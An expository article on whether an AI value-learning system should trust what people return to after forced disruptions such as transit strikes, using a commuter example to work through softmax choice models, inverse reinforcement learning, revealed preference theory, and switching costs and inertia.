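# What people return to after forced disruption as evidence for preference learning

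## Preference learning and three kinds of evidence

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which researchers build systems that infer what people want from what they do and say. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary days, but some comes from days when something has gone wrong. Suppose a commuter takes the underground to work every weekday. A strike stops the trains on a Wednesday and Thursday, so the commuter goes by bus. On Friday the trains run normally again. If the commuter takes the train that day, does that show a preference for the train? If the commuter takes the bus again, was the bus the better choice all along?

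In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied a two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014 and treated staying with a new route as a sign that the traveller preferred it. The strike was an imposed shock, an event outside a person's control that temporarily removes their usual option. Other examples are lockdowns that close offices and schools, and shortages that take a familiar brand off the shelves. After such a shock, some people return to the earlier arrangement and others stay with the replacement. What a machine should conclude from either choice depends on how it infers preferences from behaviour.

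### Value learning and reward functions

A value-learning system is an AI system that infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour and statements, and acts on what it infers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the main argument for building one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. People can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine that pursues a fixed, written objective is likely to pursue the wrong one. Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Some consumer products already use limited versions of this idea. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT now writes a profile of each user based on past conversations and updates it in the background,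 so that someone who comes home from a trip no longer gets recommendations for the place they left.

Researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, a numerical score over situations and actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the score, and the machine learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the machine observes the behaviour and has to find the score. For the commuter, the score might combine minutes of travel, fare, crowding and the number of changes, and the system would look for weights that make the observed journeys good choices. Ng and Russell noted that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a score of zero for everything makes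 all routes equally good, so it fits any journey.

Route choice is one of the problems IRL has handled best. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the method alongside its older counterpart in economics. They describe a model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in data held back for testing. They also describe a later model, fitted by Google Maps researchers to 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

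All of this requires a choice model, an assumed link from preferences to behaviour that also covers errors, habits and costs. The commuter who boards the train on Friday may like the train better, but may also have already paid for a season ticket, never found out how often the bus runs, or walked to the station half asleep out of habit. The journey looks the same in every case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws attention to an extreme version of this difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann worked out in 2018. A system that assumes nothing about the kinds of mistake people make cannot rule out that a person is systematically choosing what they want least, even if it favours simpler explanations.

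### The softmax rule

The choice model that AI researchers use most often goes by several names: softmax, Boltzmann rationality or, among economists, the logit model. For two options, A and B, it gives the probability of choosing A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)/σ))

where uA and uB are the utilities of the two options to the person (how good each one is, on some common scale) and σ, which is greater than zero, measures how noisy the choices are. When the utilities are equal the probability is one half. As σ shrinks towards zero the person picks the better option every time, and as σ grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

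Rawat and Rust trace the formula to 1973 work by the economist Daniel McFadden. It follows from assumptions about how people choose. Each option has a utility that an outsider could in principle estimate, plus a shock that only the person knows about, such as a headache that makes a crowded carriage unbearable this morning or a friend who will be on the bus. The person adds the two and takes the option with the larger sum. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, the probability that the person chooses A is exactly the expression above.

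Suppose the train (A) is better than the bus (B) by one unit, and σ is also one. The probability of taking the train is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. The commuter takes the train on about 73% of mornings and the bus on about 27%, although their preference never changes. One bus journey is therefore unsurprising even for someone who prefers the train.

The noise can represent either hidden reasons or mistakes. In the economists' version, a commuter who takes the bus on a bad morning has chosen correctly, for reasons nobody else can see. Some versions of IRL use much the same formula but treat such choices as mistakes. A system that plans the commuter's journeys should respect a hidden reason but might try to prevent a mistake, and it cannot tell which it is dealing with from the journeys alone.

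The same arithmetic shows how strong the evidence from a single journey is. Suppose the commuter prefers either the train by one unit or the bus by one unit, and takes the train on Friday. The probability of that choice is 0.73 under the train hypothesis and 0.27 under the bus hypothesis. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which means the choice is about 2.7 times as probable under the train hypothesis. An observer who began with even odds should now give the train hypothesis a probability of 73%. An observer who had good reason to think the bus hypothesis four times as likely should give the train hypothesis only about 40%, and still consider the bus hypothesis more likely. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) extended this updating from two hypotheses to whole reward functions, combining prior knowledge with a person's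 actions to get a probability for each candidate.

The ratio depends on the rival hypothesis and on the assumed noise. Against the hypothesis that the commuter has no preference, the same train journey has a ratio of only about 1.5. If σ is five instead of one, the ratio between the train and bus hypotheses falls from 2.7 to 1.2, and the journey provides almost no evidence. Repeated journeys provide more evidence, but perhaps less than they seem to. Five train journeys in a row give a combined ratio of about 148 if the commuter decides afresh each morning. If the commuter decided once, on Friday, and has followed the routine ever since, the five journeys are closer to one observation than to five.

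Tan and colleagues object to softmax because people depart from their best option in systematic ways that random noise cannot capture. People settle for what is good enough, and they respond to how a choice is framed. They may also not yet know what they like, as with the commuter on the first morning of the strike. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning. They assume that the learner's average regret, the reward lost per step by not always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero over time. In the simplest setting, where the same choice recurs, the observer can do well with the crude assumption that the learner's most recent action is the best one. The observer's total error then exceeds the learner's by at most a small constant.

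That is a reasonable reason to look at later choices, but it has limits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer of such a learner can identify the favourite option but cannot in general recover how much better it is. The guarantee also covers only people who home in on the best option, so it excludes someone who has taken a poor route for ten years and never tried another.

### Before, during and after

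An imposed shock divides a person's choices into three periods.

- Before the shock, the usual option is available and the person mostly uses it. The alternatives are available too, but the person may never have tried them.
- During the shock, the usual option is missing. An in-shock choice is a choice from the options that remained.
- After the shock, the usual option is available again, and the person has some experience of the replacement. Going back, or reversion, means resuming the earlier arrangement; staying, or persistence, means keeping the replacement.

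On Wednesday, when the train was not available, the commuter chose the bus over walking, cycling or working from home. Under the softmax rule, this choice is direct evidence only of how the bus compares with those other options. A system can use it as indirect evidence of how the bus compares with the train, but only if it already has some estimate of how the train compares with, say, walking. Friday's choice is the first between the train and a bus the commuter has actually ridden.

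A stated preference is what a person says they want in a survey, a rating or a hypothetical choice. Researchers can ask for one at any point on this timeline, but the answer will draw on different knowledge each time. Before the strike, the commuter is guessing about a bus they have never taken. During the strike, the bus is probably fuller than usual. By the following week, the commuter has tried both the bus and the train, though perhaps only the train under roughly normal conditions. Tan and colleagues note that researchers also apply the softmax rule to stated comparisons, so a system can put answers and journeys on one scale, but it still has to set a noise level for each.

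Behaviour after the shock, too, may not divide neatly into going back and staying. An office worker might, for example, go in five days a week before a lockdown, work from home throughout it, and go in three days a week afterwards. A system that treated each weekday as a separate choice between office and home would record the office being chosen 60% of the time and, with σ equal to one, infer a utility gap of about 0.4, which is close to indifference. But three days of meetings and two of quiet might suit the worker far better than five of either. To represent that preference, the system has to count the mixture as an option in its own right, and it has to account for whether the employer offered any such option before the lockdown. If not, the worker has taken up something that was previously unavailable, and a comparison with the old five days gives little evidence of what they would have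 chosen then.

Timing also matters, because a commuter who takes the bus on Friday may have switched for good or may still be comparing options. Only their choices over the following weeks can show which.

### Which evidence should count for more?

Designers of personal AI systems already have to weigh what users do against what they say, and they disagree on how. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) describes an agent that gives reliable explicit feedback more weight than noisier patterns of behaviour. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) instead describes a system that builds its picture of the user from interaction logs alone. The paper lists the ambiguity of those logs among the difficulties, because an abandoned session can mean several things and preferences drift as a user's circumstances change.

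*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. In its experiment, 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then, with those choices in view, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of a language model the choices and another copy the instructions, and had both predict what the same person would pick in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent with the instructions 71%. An agent given only two past choices predicted as accurately as the one with the instructions.

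A gap of three points is not large, and results varied considerably between participants. About half conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better with instructions, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference. Much of the gap came from the difficulty of writing instructions, since those written by an AI worked about as well as choices. Participants also picked the agent that worked better for them no more often than chance would predict. Ellis and Huang scored both agents against later choices, so behaviour was both the standard and one of the methods being tested. Instructions that described what a person would want on reflection, but does not choose, would have counted as errors.

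Unlike the participants in that experiment, the commuter and the office worker lost an option and then got it back. The open question is whether a value-learning system should therefore give their later behaviour more weight than either their survey answers or the choices they made during the disruption. The case for doing so is that they have now tried the replacement and are apparently free to drop it, but this depends on several conditions. The earlier arrangement has to be available again in practice, and the choice has to be the person's own, which it may not be if an employer orders everyone back to their desks. The replacement also needs a fair trial, and two wet mornings on an overcrowded bus may not be enough. Switching may take enough money or effort to keep people where they are, whatever they prefer. The disruption may even have changed what the person wants, and people sometimes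 go back to things, such as cigarettes, that they had sincerely hoped to give up. Any of these conditions can fail independently, so the answer depends on examining each one separately.

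## Revealed preference and the argument for trusting what people go back to

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach they call revealed preference. If a shopper buys one thing when another was also affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the thing bought. Tan and colleagues trace the assumptions of IRL back to this tradition. But the textbook version of the theory has the awkward consequence that a commuter who goes back to the train after a strike tells an observer nothing new, while one who stays on the bus would tell the observer something new.

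### The weak axiom

Paul Samuelson started the approach in 1938. Economists at the time explained demand by utility, which they widely considered unmeasurable, and Samuelson wanted to derive the same restrictions on demand from observable choices alone. He only partly succeeded. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Hendrik Houthakker supplied the missing conditions in 1950, and that economists went on to use the results to build utility functions from choice data, even though the project had set out to eliminate utility. Samuelson put the phrase "revealed preference" in the title of a 1948 paper, and Hands (2014) argues in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that it names a broad framework containing several different theories.

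The condition that matters most here is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who picks A when B is available should not later pick B, and pass over A, when A is available. To put it exactly, let C(M) be the set of options a person is willing to choose from a menu M. Usually the set has one member, but it has two if the person would be happy with either. The axiom is then:

If a person is willing to choose A from a menu that also contains B, then from any menu containing both, they are willing to choose B only if they are also willing to choose A.

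The last part allows for ties. A person who does not care whether they get A or B can pick either without breaking the rule.

The weak axiom rules out only direct reversals. Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, point out that choices can pass this test and still not fit a single ranking. A commuter might choose the train over the bus, the bus over a bicycle, and the bicycle over the train. No pair of options reverses, but no ranking without ties could produce all three choices. Stronger axioms exclude such cycles, and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses one as a test within IRL. By Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, a record of purchases passes the test exactly when some utility function fits it. As with reward functions, many utility functions fit equally well,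 so Krishnamurthy recovers a set of them. For a commuter who once chose the train over the bus, the set includes every function that scores the train at least as high as the bus, whatever the size of the gap.

### What the axiom implies about a strike

If we call the train A and the bus B, and ignore all other options, the menu is {A, B} before the strike, {B} during it and {A, B} afterwards.

On Tuesday, before the strike, the commuter chooses the train (A) over B, which is enough to reveal a preference. As the economist Bernheim explains, when the weak axiom holds, "x is strictly revealed preferred to y" means only that the person chooses x, and not y, from the pair. On Wednesday B is the only option, so taking it reveals nothing about which of the two the commuter prefers. On Friday the train is back, and unless the commuter is indifferent, the axiom permits only that choice. An observer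 who accepts the theory was already certain the commuter would take the train, so they learn nothing from seeing it happen. The commuter's return reveals no more than the choices of a neighbour whose line never closed.

The softmax rule changes this only slightly. Friday's train journey has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of the train, the same as Monday's and Tuesday's. If the record held 200 train journeys before the strike, it now holds 201, and neither theory gives a reason to weight the last one more heavily.

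A commuter who picks A from {A, B} on Tuesday but stays with B when choosing from {A, B} on Friday has violated the weak axiom, unless they were indifferent all along or something changed in between. They may have learned how long the bus takes, the train may have got worse, or their tastes may have shifted. The formal theory can't represent these changes because C depends only on the menu, not on the date or what the person has learned. Schenone (2023) proves that the weak axiom is equivalent to two conditions combined. One guarantees that the revealed ranking is complete and transitive, and the other guarantees that the ranking accounts for the choices. A violation therefore means that at least one condition has failed, but it doesn't show which.

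In the textbook theory, then, the people worth watching after a strike are those who do not go back, and Larcom and colleagues looked for the strike's benefits in this group. Giving extra weight to going back requires doubting the choice made before the strike. Perhaps the commuter took the train for years without once comparing it with the bus. In that case the 200 earlier journeys reflect only a routine, and Friday's is the first to reflect a comparison. This suspicion is reasonable, but it justifies trusting Friday's choice only if whatever made Tuesday's journey poor evidence was gone by Friday.

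### The argument in five premises

Spelled out in full, the case for trusting what people go back to needs five premises:

1. Both options are open again after the shock, and the person decides between them.
2. The person gave the replacement a fair trial.
3. Going back took an active choice.
4. The shock did not change the person's tastes.
5. A free and informed choice is what a value-learning system should promote.

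If all five premises hold, the system should give the later choice more weight than survey answers or choices made during the shock. Several of the premises address concerns that economists have already identified. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call a person's actual interests "normative preferences" and list five circumstances in which choices are likely to depart from them: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future.

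The argument for trusting what people go back to assumes that both options are open. The weeks after a shock are often the first time people can choose between two arrangements having tried both. But sometimes they have no choice, as when an employer orders staff back to the office. The options on offer can also give people information that affects their choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor who would happily stay at a friend's house for tea leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the visitor has learned something about the friend. Similarly, a commuter who stays on the bus after a train strike may like the train as much as ever but expect another strike.

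**The trial was fair.** People learn much more readily from their own experience than from other people's. Beshears and colleagues report that after the collapse of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing wiped out retirement accounts full of those companies' shares, workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employer's stock. By contrast, in credit card data that the paper cites, new account holders paid four times as much in fees as people with at least four years' experience, and each fee someone paid cut their chance of paying it again the next month by a third. The new customers paid more because they had yet to learn how to manage the account, not because they preferred paying late fees.

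For this reason, Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to choices people make after long experience. They draw on the economist Charles Plott, who described decisions as moving from noisy and error-prone, to systematic but still naive, to stable and rational. If a strike moves someone along that path, their later choice deserves more trust. But the recommendation applies to stationary environments, where conditions stay much the same while people learn, and a strike changes those conditions. The commuter has also had only two days on an unusually crowded bus, while the experienced card holders had four years with their cards. The commuter may have learned a good deal about strike days but very little about ordinary Fridays.

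**Going back was active.** Defaults can greatly change what people appear to want. Beshears and colleagues studied four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. Six months after starting work, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the plan if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Tastes for saving are unlikely to have differed that much. Some firms have instead required new staff to state a decision either way. At one, about 95% did so, and enrolment was between the levels that the two defaults produced.

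A strike resembles that compulsory form while it lasts, because the usual default is missing and the commuter has to pick something. By Friday the default is back. Suppose an observer thinks the commuter was equally likely to have compared the two options that morning or to have walked to the station on autopilot, and that on autopilot they take the train whatever they prefer. With the utility gap and noise used earlier, the probability of a train journey is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.87 if the commuter prefers the train, and 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.63 if they prefer the bus. The likelihood ratio for a train journey therefore falls from 2.7 to about 1.4. A bus journey cannot have come from the old routine, so its likelihood ratio is still 2.7 in favour of the bus.

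After a long shock, going back can become the deliberate choice. Someone who has worked at home for two years may carry on without thinking about it, whereas going back to the office means getting up earlier and finding the train pass. Going back then has the larger ratio. Which choice took an active decision therefore depends on how long the shock lasted and what had become routine by the end of it, separately from how hard it is to switch.

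The argument assumes that the disruption did not change people's tastes. If it changed the commuter's, Friday's choice shows the new tastes and cannot correct an earlier reading of the old ones. The assumption is sensible for short shocks and ordinary goods, since two days on a bus are unlikely to change how much someone minds standing up. Going back is also weak evidence that a person's tastes stayed the same, because someone with unchanged tastes would go back too. But habituation shapes some preferences, such as those for food, and a shortage that lasts months gives it time to work. Some psychologists also doubt that people always have settled tastes. They think people construct an overall preference when asked for it, and that how the question is asked affects the result.

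Free and informed choices deserve more weight. The obvious alternative is to let someone else judge what is good for the commuter. Even Beshears and colleagues, who document many errors in people's choices, write that they would take consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if those were the only options. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a person's ideally considered preferences as those they would have after thorough, calm deliberation with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. These preferences are hard to discover, but a commuter who has tried both routes is closer to having them than one who has tried only the train.

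This premise is weakest when people choose between now and later, and addiction is the extreme case. Beshears and colleagues give a numerical example that fits a commuter who cycled during the strike. Suppose cycling takes 4 units of effort in the morning and brings 6 units of benefit in the following period, and the commuter gives anything that isn't immediate half its full weight. A week ahead, the commuter values the ride at −(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1 and intends to cycle. On the morning itself, the ride's value is −4 + (½ × 6) = −1, so the commuter takes the train. The commuter chooses freely and knows everything relevant both times. Going back to the train reveals one of two conflicting preferences, but the behaviour doesn't show which one a machine ought to serve.

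### What a choice can reveal

All of this assumes that a choice can misrepresent what somebody wants, and some theorists reject that assumption. Beck distinguishes three ideas called revealed preference theory. The first is the research programme of deriving utility functions from choices. The second is the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices. The third and most contested, which Beck calls behaviourism, is the claim that preferences, at least in economics, are just patterns in choice.

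For a behaviourist, the commuter's Friday journey would be part of what having a preference for the train consists in, not evidence of some further fact. A behaviourist would also find it hard to say that Tuesday's identical journey was misleading because the commuter was not paying attention. The five-premise argument depends on that claim, so it fits better with mentalism, the rival view that preferences are states of mind that lead to choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism by comparing preferences to electrons, which scientists also cannot observe directly but take to be real. On the other side, Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the complaint that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh replies that an explanation can work by unifying many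 cases, without identifying their causes.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, an early and influential attack on revealed preference, Sen (1973) argued that people sometimes follow rules of conduct that depart from their own preferences. In the standard illustration, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. The guest likes apples equally well in both cases. Likewise, an office worker may go back after a lockdown because nobody on the team wants to be the only one missing. The worker has chosen the office freely but may still prefer to work at home.

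The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the person believes. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later food choices badly. Similarly, suppose the commuter goes back to the train believing that the bus takes 50 minutes, as it did during the strike, although it takes 35 in normal traffic. The commuter would take the train whether or not they would prefer it to a 35-minute bus ride, so the observer also needs to know how long the commuter thinks the bus takes.

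Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but tries to confine them to the description of the options. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to fit what the person believes about the options and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the person's choice. The commuter's return to the train then correctly shows a preference for the train over "a bus that takes 50 minutes", without requiring any conclusion about the faster bus.

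This approach also helps with the puzzle about the strike. Before the strike, the commuter chose the train over a bus they had never tried. Afterwards, they chose between the train and a bus they had ridden. If those count as different options, a commuter who stays on the bus has not reversed an earlier choice, and one who goes back to the train has made a comparison not previously observed. Going back then provides new evidence, unless the commuter already knew the bus so well that riding it didn't change what they believed.

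However, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) warn in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if analysts wrote every feature of a decision into the description of the options, each option would appear in only one decision, and past choices would give no guidance about future ones. Somebody has to decide which differences matter. Beck objects to Thoma that this requires knowing what motivates the person. Having ridden the bus matters to the description because commuters care about journey times, whereas the colour of the bus presumably does not. If that is right, the observer needs some idea of the commuter's preferences before the choices can reveal them. The observer can get this from other choices, or by asking, but not from Friday's journey alone.

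### Which choices should count

Bernheim and Rangel take a position between the two camps. They base judgements of welfare on choices and avoid claims about underlying preferences, but they do not insist that every choice counts. In their framework a choice situation has two parts, written (X, d). X is the set of options, given the information available to the person. The other part, d, is what they call an ancillary condition, something that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person should not treat as relevant. Their examples include the time of the choice, which option carries the label "status quo", and how prominent the default is. They then define a ranking, P*:

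x P* y if, in every choice situation that counts and in which both x and y are available, the person never chooses y.

This ranking never contradicts a choice that counts, and it has no cycles, but it can leave two options unranked. If a commuter took the train every day before the strike and every day since, then train P* bus holds, because the strike days, when the train was unavailable, don't count. If another commuter switched to the bus after the strike, and the date is only an ancillary condition, then neither option ranks above the other. The same is true for someone who took the bus once in 200 mornings and the train on the rest.

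To get further, an analyst has to discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misperceived the options, for example through inattention, faulty memory or a bad forecast. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping off the kerb and get hit by a car from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be hit. Evidence for discarding a choice can come from outside the choice, such as a simple test of what the person knew. If the commuter who switched didn't know before the strike that the bus ran every six minutes, the analyst can discard the journeys made before it, which leaves a clear ranking with the bus first.

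If we discard the earlier journeys of the commuter who went back, the train still ranks first, but the evidence for that ranking now comes entirely from the journeys since the strike. Those journeys have to pass the same test, and they would fail it if the commuter still thought the bus took 50 minutes.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with going by whatever a person chooses most often. There are many ways to count choice situations, and people may decide best in a rare one. The second point is the most helpful part of their paper for anyone who wants to trust later behaviour, because it allows one well-informed choice on a Friday to outweigh 200 choices made on sleepy mornings, but it doesn't justify assuming that the Friday choice was well informed.

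Identifying mistakes is also not enough when a person's choices conflict without any mistake. The commuter who plans on Sunday to cycle but takes the train on Monday understands both options on both days. Some people would trust the plan because the commuter made it away from the temptation, while others would trust the journey because people may appreciate effort and comfort properly only when they are about to feel them. A machine could ask the commuter which choice to respect, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer would be another choice, and someone could then ask whether to respect that one. If the machine asks before Monday morning, the commuter will also be as far from the temptation as when they made the plan.

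## Switching costs, habit and learning

A commuter can know which route is better and still not take it, because changing routes takes effort. They may have to look up a timetable, buy a different ticket or leave home ten minutes earlier. The third premise of the argument, that going back took an active choice, depends on which choice requires this effort. People may stay with an arrangement only to avoid the effort of leaving it, whether it is the train before a strike or the bus after one.

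A past choice can affect a present one through switching costs, habit formation or learning. A switching cost is the one-off money, effort or attention needed to change from one option to another. With habit formation, using an option makes it more valuable or easier to use. Learning changes what a person believes about the options. Economists call all three state dependence, their term for any causal effect of past choice on present choice. Each could keep a commuter on the bus after the trains are running again, but a value-learning system should not treat them alike. A commuter who stays only because of a switching cost might welcome help getting back to the train, whereas one who has discovered that the bus is quicker would not.

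### A model of going back

Let d be the advantage of the old option A (the train) over the replacement B (the bus), on the utility scale used earlier. It is negative if the bus is better for this commuter. Let s be the switching cost, which the commuter incurs each time they change from one to the other. Suppose for now that the commuter knows d, chooses without noise and thinks only about today.

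Before the strike, the commuter is on the train. Moving to the bus would lose d and also cost s, so they stay on the train if

d > −s

After the strike, the commuter is on the bus. Going back gains d but costs s, so they go back only if

d > s

If they stay on the bus, an observer can conclude only that d < s.

With s equal to 2, someone who takes the train before the strike may prefer it, or may prefer the bus by up to two units. Someone who goes back to the train afterwards must prefer it by more than two units. Anyone whose d lies between −2 and 2 stays with whichever they are already using, so they take the train until the strike and the bus from then on. In the textbook theory, an observer learned something new when a commuter stayed on the bus but not when one went back to the train, and a switching cost reverses this.

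With noise, the probability of choosing the train changes gradually around each threshold instead of jumping. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, a commuter already on the train stays on it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(d + s))), and a commuter on the bus returns to the train with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(d − s))). The table compares the hypotheses that the train is better by one unit (d = 1) and that the bus is better by one unit (d = −1), with s still equal to 2.

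| What the observer sees | Probability if d = 1 | Probability if d = −1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the train before the strike | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.3 for the train |
| Goes back to the train, when going back costs s | 0.27 | 0.05 | 5.7 for the train |
| Stays on the bus, when going back costs s | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.3 for the bus |
| Goes back to the train, when staying on the bus costs s | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.3 for the train |
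| Stays on the bus, when staying costs s | 0.05 | 0.27 | 5.7 for the bus |

Without a switching cost, a single train journey had a likelihood ratio of 2.7. When going back takes effort, the ratio rises to 5.7, so an observer who began with even odds should be 85% confident that the commuter prefers the train. If the commuter stays on the bus, the same observer should be only 57% confident that the commuter prefers the bus. Returns to the train are also rare, because even a commuter who prefers it has only a 27% chance of going back on any one morning.

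Evidence from staying can accumulate, but only if the commuter reconsiders every morning. In that case, ten mornings in a row on the bus give a combined ratio of about 14 in favour of the bus.

The last two rows of the table describe a commuter for whom the train becomes the default again when service resumes. The season ticket is still valid and the walk to the station is automatic, so taking the bus is now the option that takes effort. In this case, returning to the train has a ratio of only 1.3, close to the 1.4 calculated earlier for a commuter who might be on autopilot. The same Friday journey can therefore be strong or weak evidence depending on which option took effort, so the observer has to know which one that was.

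Usually the observer doesn't know the switching cost s either. Suppose s is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. Going back then favors the train by a ratio of about 3.2, and staying favors the bus by a ratio of about 1.7. Some of the people who go back just find changing easy. A system can try to estimate d and s together from a longer record. Aguirregabiria (2022), in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, proves that within a standard model of shopping, four purchases per household are enough to measure the combined effect of habits and switching costs, with no assumption about how tastes vary between households.

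So far the commuter has thought only about today. Someone who looks ahead will compare the one-off cost of going back with the advantage on every later day as well. Let β, the discount factor, be the weight they give to tomorrow relative to today, somewhere between 0 and 1. If they expect to stay on the train once they are back, the total gain is d + βd + β²d + …, which adds up to d/(1 − β), so they go back if

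d/(1 − β) > s

At β = 0 this reduces to the short-sighted rule. At β = 0.99, the total is 100 times the daily advantage, so a switching cost of 2 deters the commuter only if the train is better by less than 0.02 units a day.

Patience makes going back easier but less informative. A patient commuter who knew the bus well would have left the train before the strike if the bus had been better by more than 0.02 units. Their old routine had already shown that d was above −0.02, and going back barely changes that bound, raising it to 0.02. So a disruption adds the most information when people were short-sighted or badly informed before it. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, tested for foresight in the brand choices of American households. They found that shoppers look ahead but give the future less weight than the real interest rate would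 imply.

People can also be patient about the distant future and impatient about today. A commuter might give everything after today half its full weight, like the would-be cyclist in the previous section, and expect to go back to the train tomorrow if they don't do it this morning. Going back today gains them one extra day of d, but they feel the whole of s now, whereas s tomorrow seems half as large. They will therefore go back today only if d > s/2. If s is 2, the train has to be better by more than one unit. If its advantage is smaller, the commuter plans every day to go back tomorrow and never does, and an observer who assumed ordinary patience would conclude that they like the bus.

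### What staying put can cost

Health insurance choices give an idea of how large these effects can be. *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2011) used six years of plan choices and medical claims for about 8,000 employees of a large American firm. In the middle of that period, the firm replaced most of its plans and required everyone to choose again. In later years, anyone who did nothing kept the plan they had.

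In the second year after the change, the more comprehensive cover became $2,000 more expensive relative to the alternatives. Employees who joined the firm that year chose at the new premiums and had no existing plan. Those who had joined one year earlier faced the same premiums but would keep their old plan unless they acted. The two groups had about 1,500 members each and were almost identical demographically, yet the newcomers were much less likely to have comprehensive cover. Using a model that also accounted for health and attitudes to risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

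In terms of d and s, the longer-serving employees were like the commuter before the strike. They stayed with A even though B could have been better for them by a considerable sum. A system that treated each renewal as a fresh endorsement would have badly overestimated how much these employees liked their plans.

Handel does not settle why they stayed. Some may never have reconsidered, and others may have found changing plans a chore. Handel used "switching costs" in the title of the 2011 working paper and changed it to "inertia" in the version published in 2013. The reason they stayed hardly matters for predicting next year's renewals, but it does matter for deciding how to help. A reminder might be enough for someone who forgot, while someone who dreads the paperwork needs another person, or a machine, to do it.

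The comparison with newcomers would also work after a strike. Somebody who moves to London the following week has no route to go back to, so their choice of train or bus doesn't depend on the cost of leaving an old route. If newcomers take the bus far more often than established commuters with similar journeys, inertia is a likely reason for the difference. But the two groups would also need to be similar in other ways, including what they know about the routes, and they probably aren't.

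Reducing inertia can leave people worse off. When Handel simulated a 75% reduction in inertia, healthier employees moved to cheaper plans, premiums for comprehensive cover rose, and few people ended up buying it. The average family lost more than $100 a year. Unlike a shopper choosing margarine, each employee had a best choice that depended on what the others chose.

### Brand loyalty, with and without a hurricane

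In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) found that s is not close to zero even in a supermarket, where changing brands involves no forms and no default, and both tubs of margarine sit on the same shelf. They studied purchases from 1993 to 1995 by households in a large Midwestern city, of whom 429 bought margarine and 355 bought refrigerated orange juice.

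Dubé and colleagues used temporary price cuts as their shocks. If a household switches from its usual juice to a discounted one and keeps buying the second juice after the price goes back up, that suggests the purchase itself had an effect. Households that had bought a Minute Maid juice on discount bought it again next time in 74% of cases, compared with an overall purchase probability of 43% for Minute Maid. This alone is weak evidence, because people who already like Minute Maid are more likely to take up the offer. The researchers therefore fitted a model that let tastes vary between households in almost any pattern, and still found an effect of the last purchase. When they shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips, which preserves tastes but removes any influence of one trip on the next, including the effect no longer improved the model's fit.

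For the median household, the effect was equivalent to a switching cost of 28% of the average price for margarine and 21% for orange juice. For a quarter of households, it was at least 75% for margarine and at least 41% for orange juice.

Dubé and colleagues also tested two other explanations for loyalty. One is that shoppers repeat a purchase because finding another brand takes time. In that case, an in-store display that draws attention to a rival should weaken their loyalty, but displays raised sales of the displayed juice and left loyalty almost unchanged. The other is that shoppers repeat a purchase because they are unsure about the other brands. Loyalty should then fade as they gain experience, and it didn't. This second test is less convincing, because the brands had been on sale for years and the households may have had nothing left to learn.

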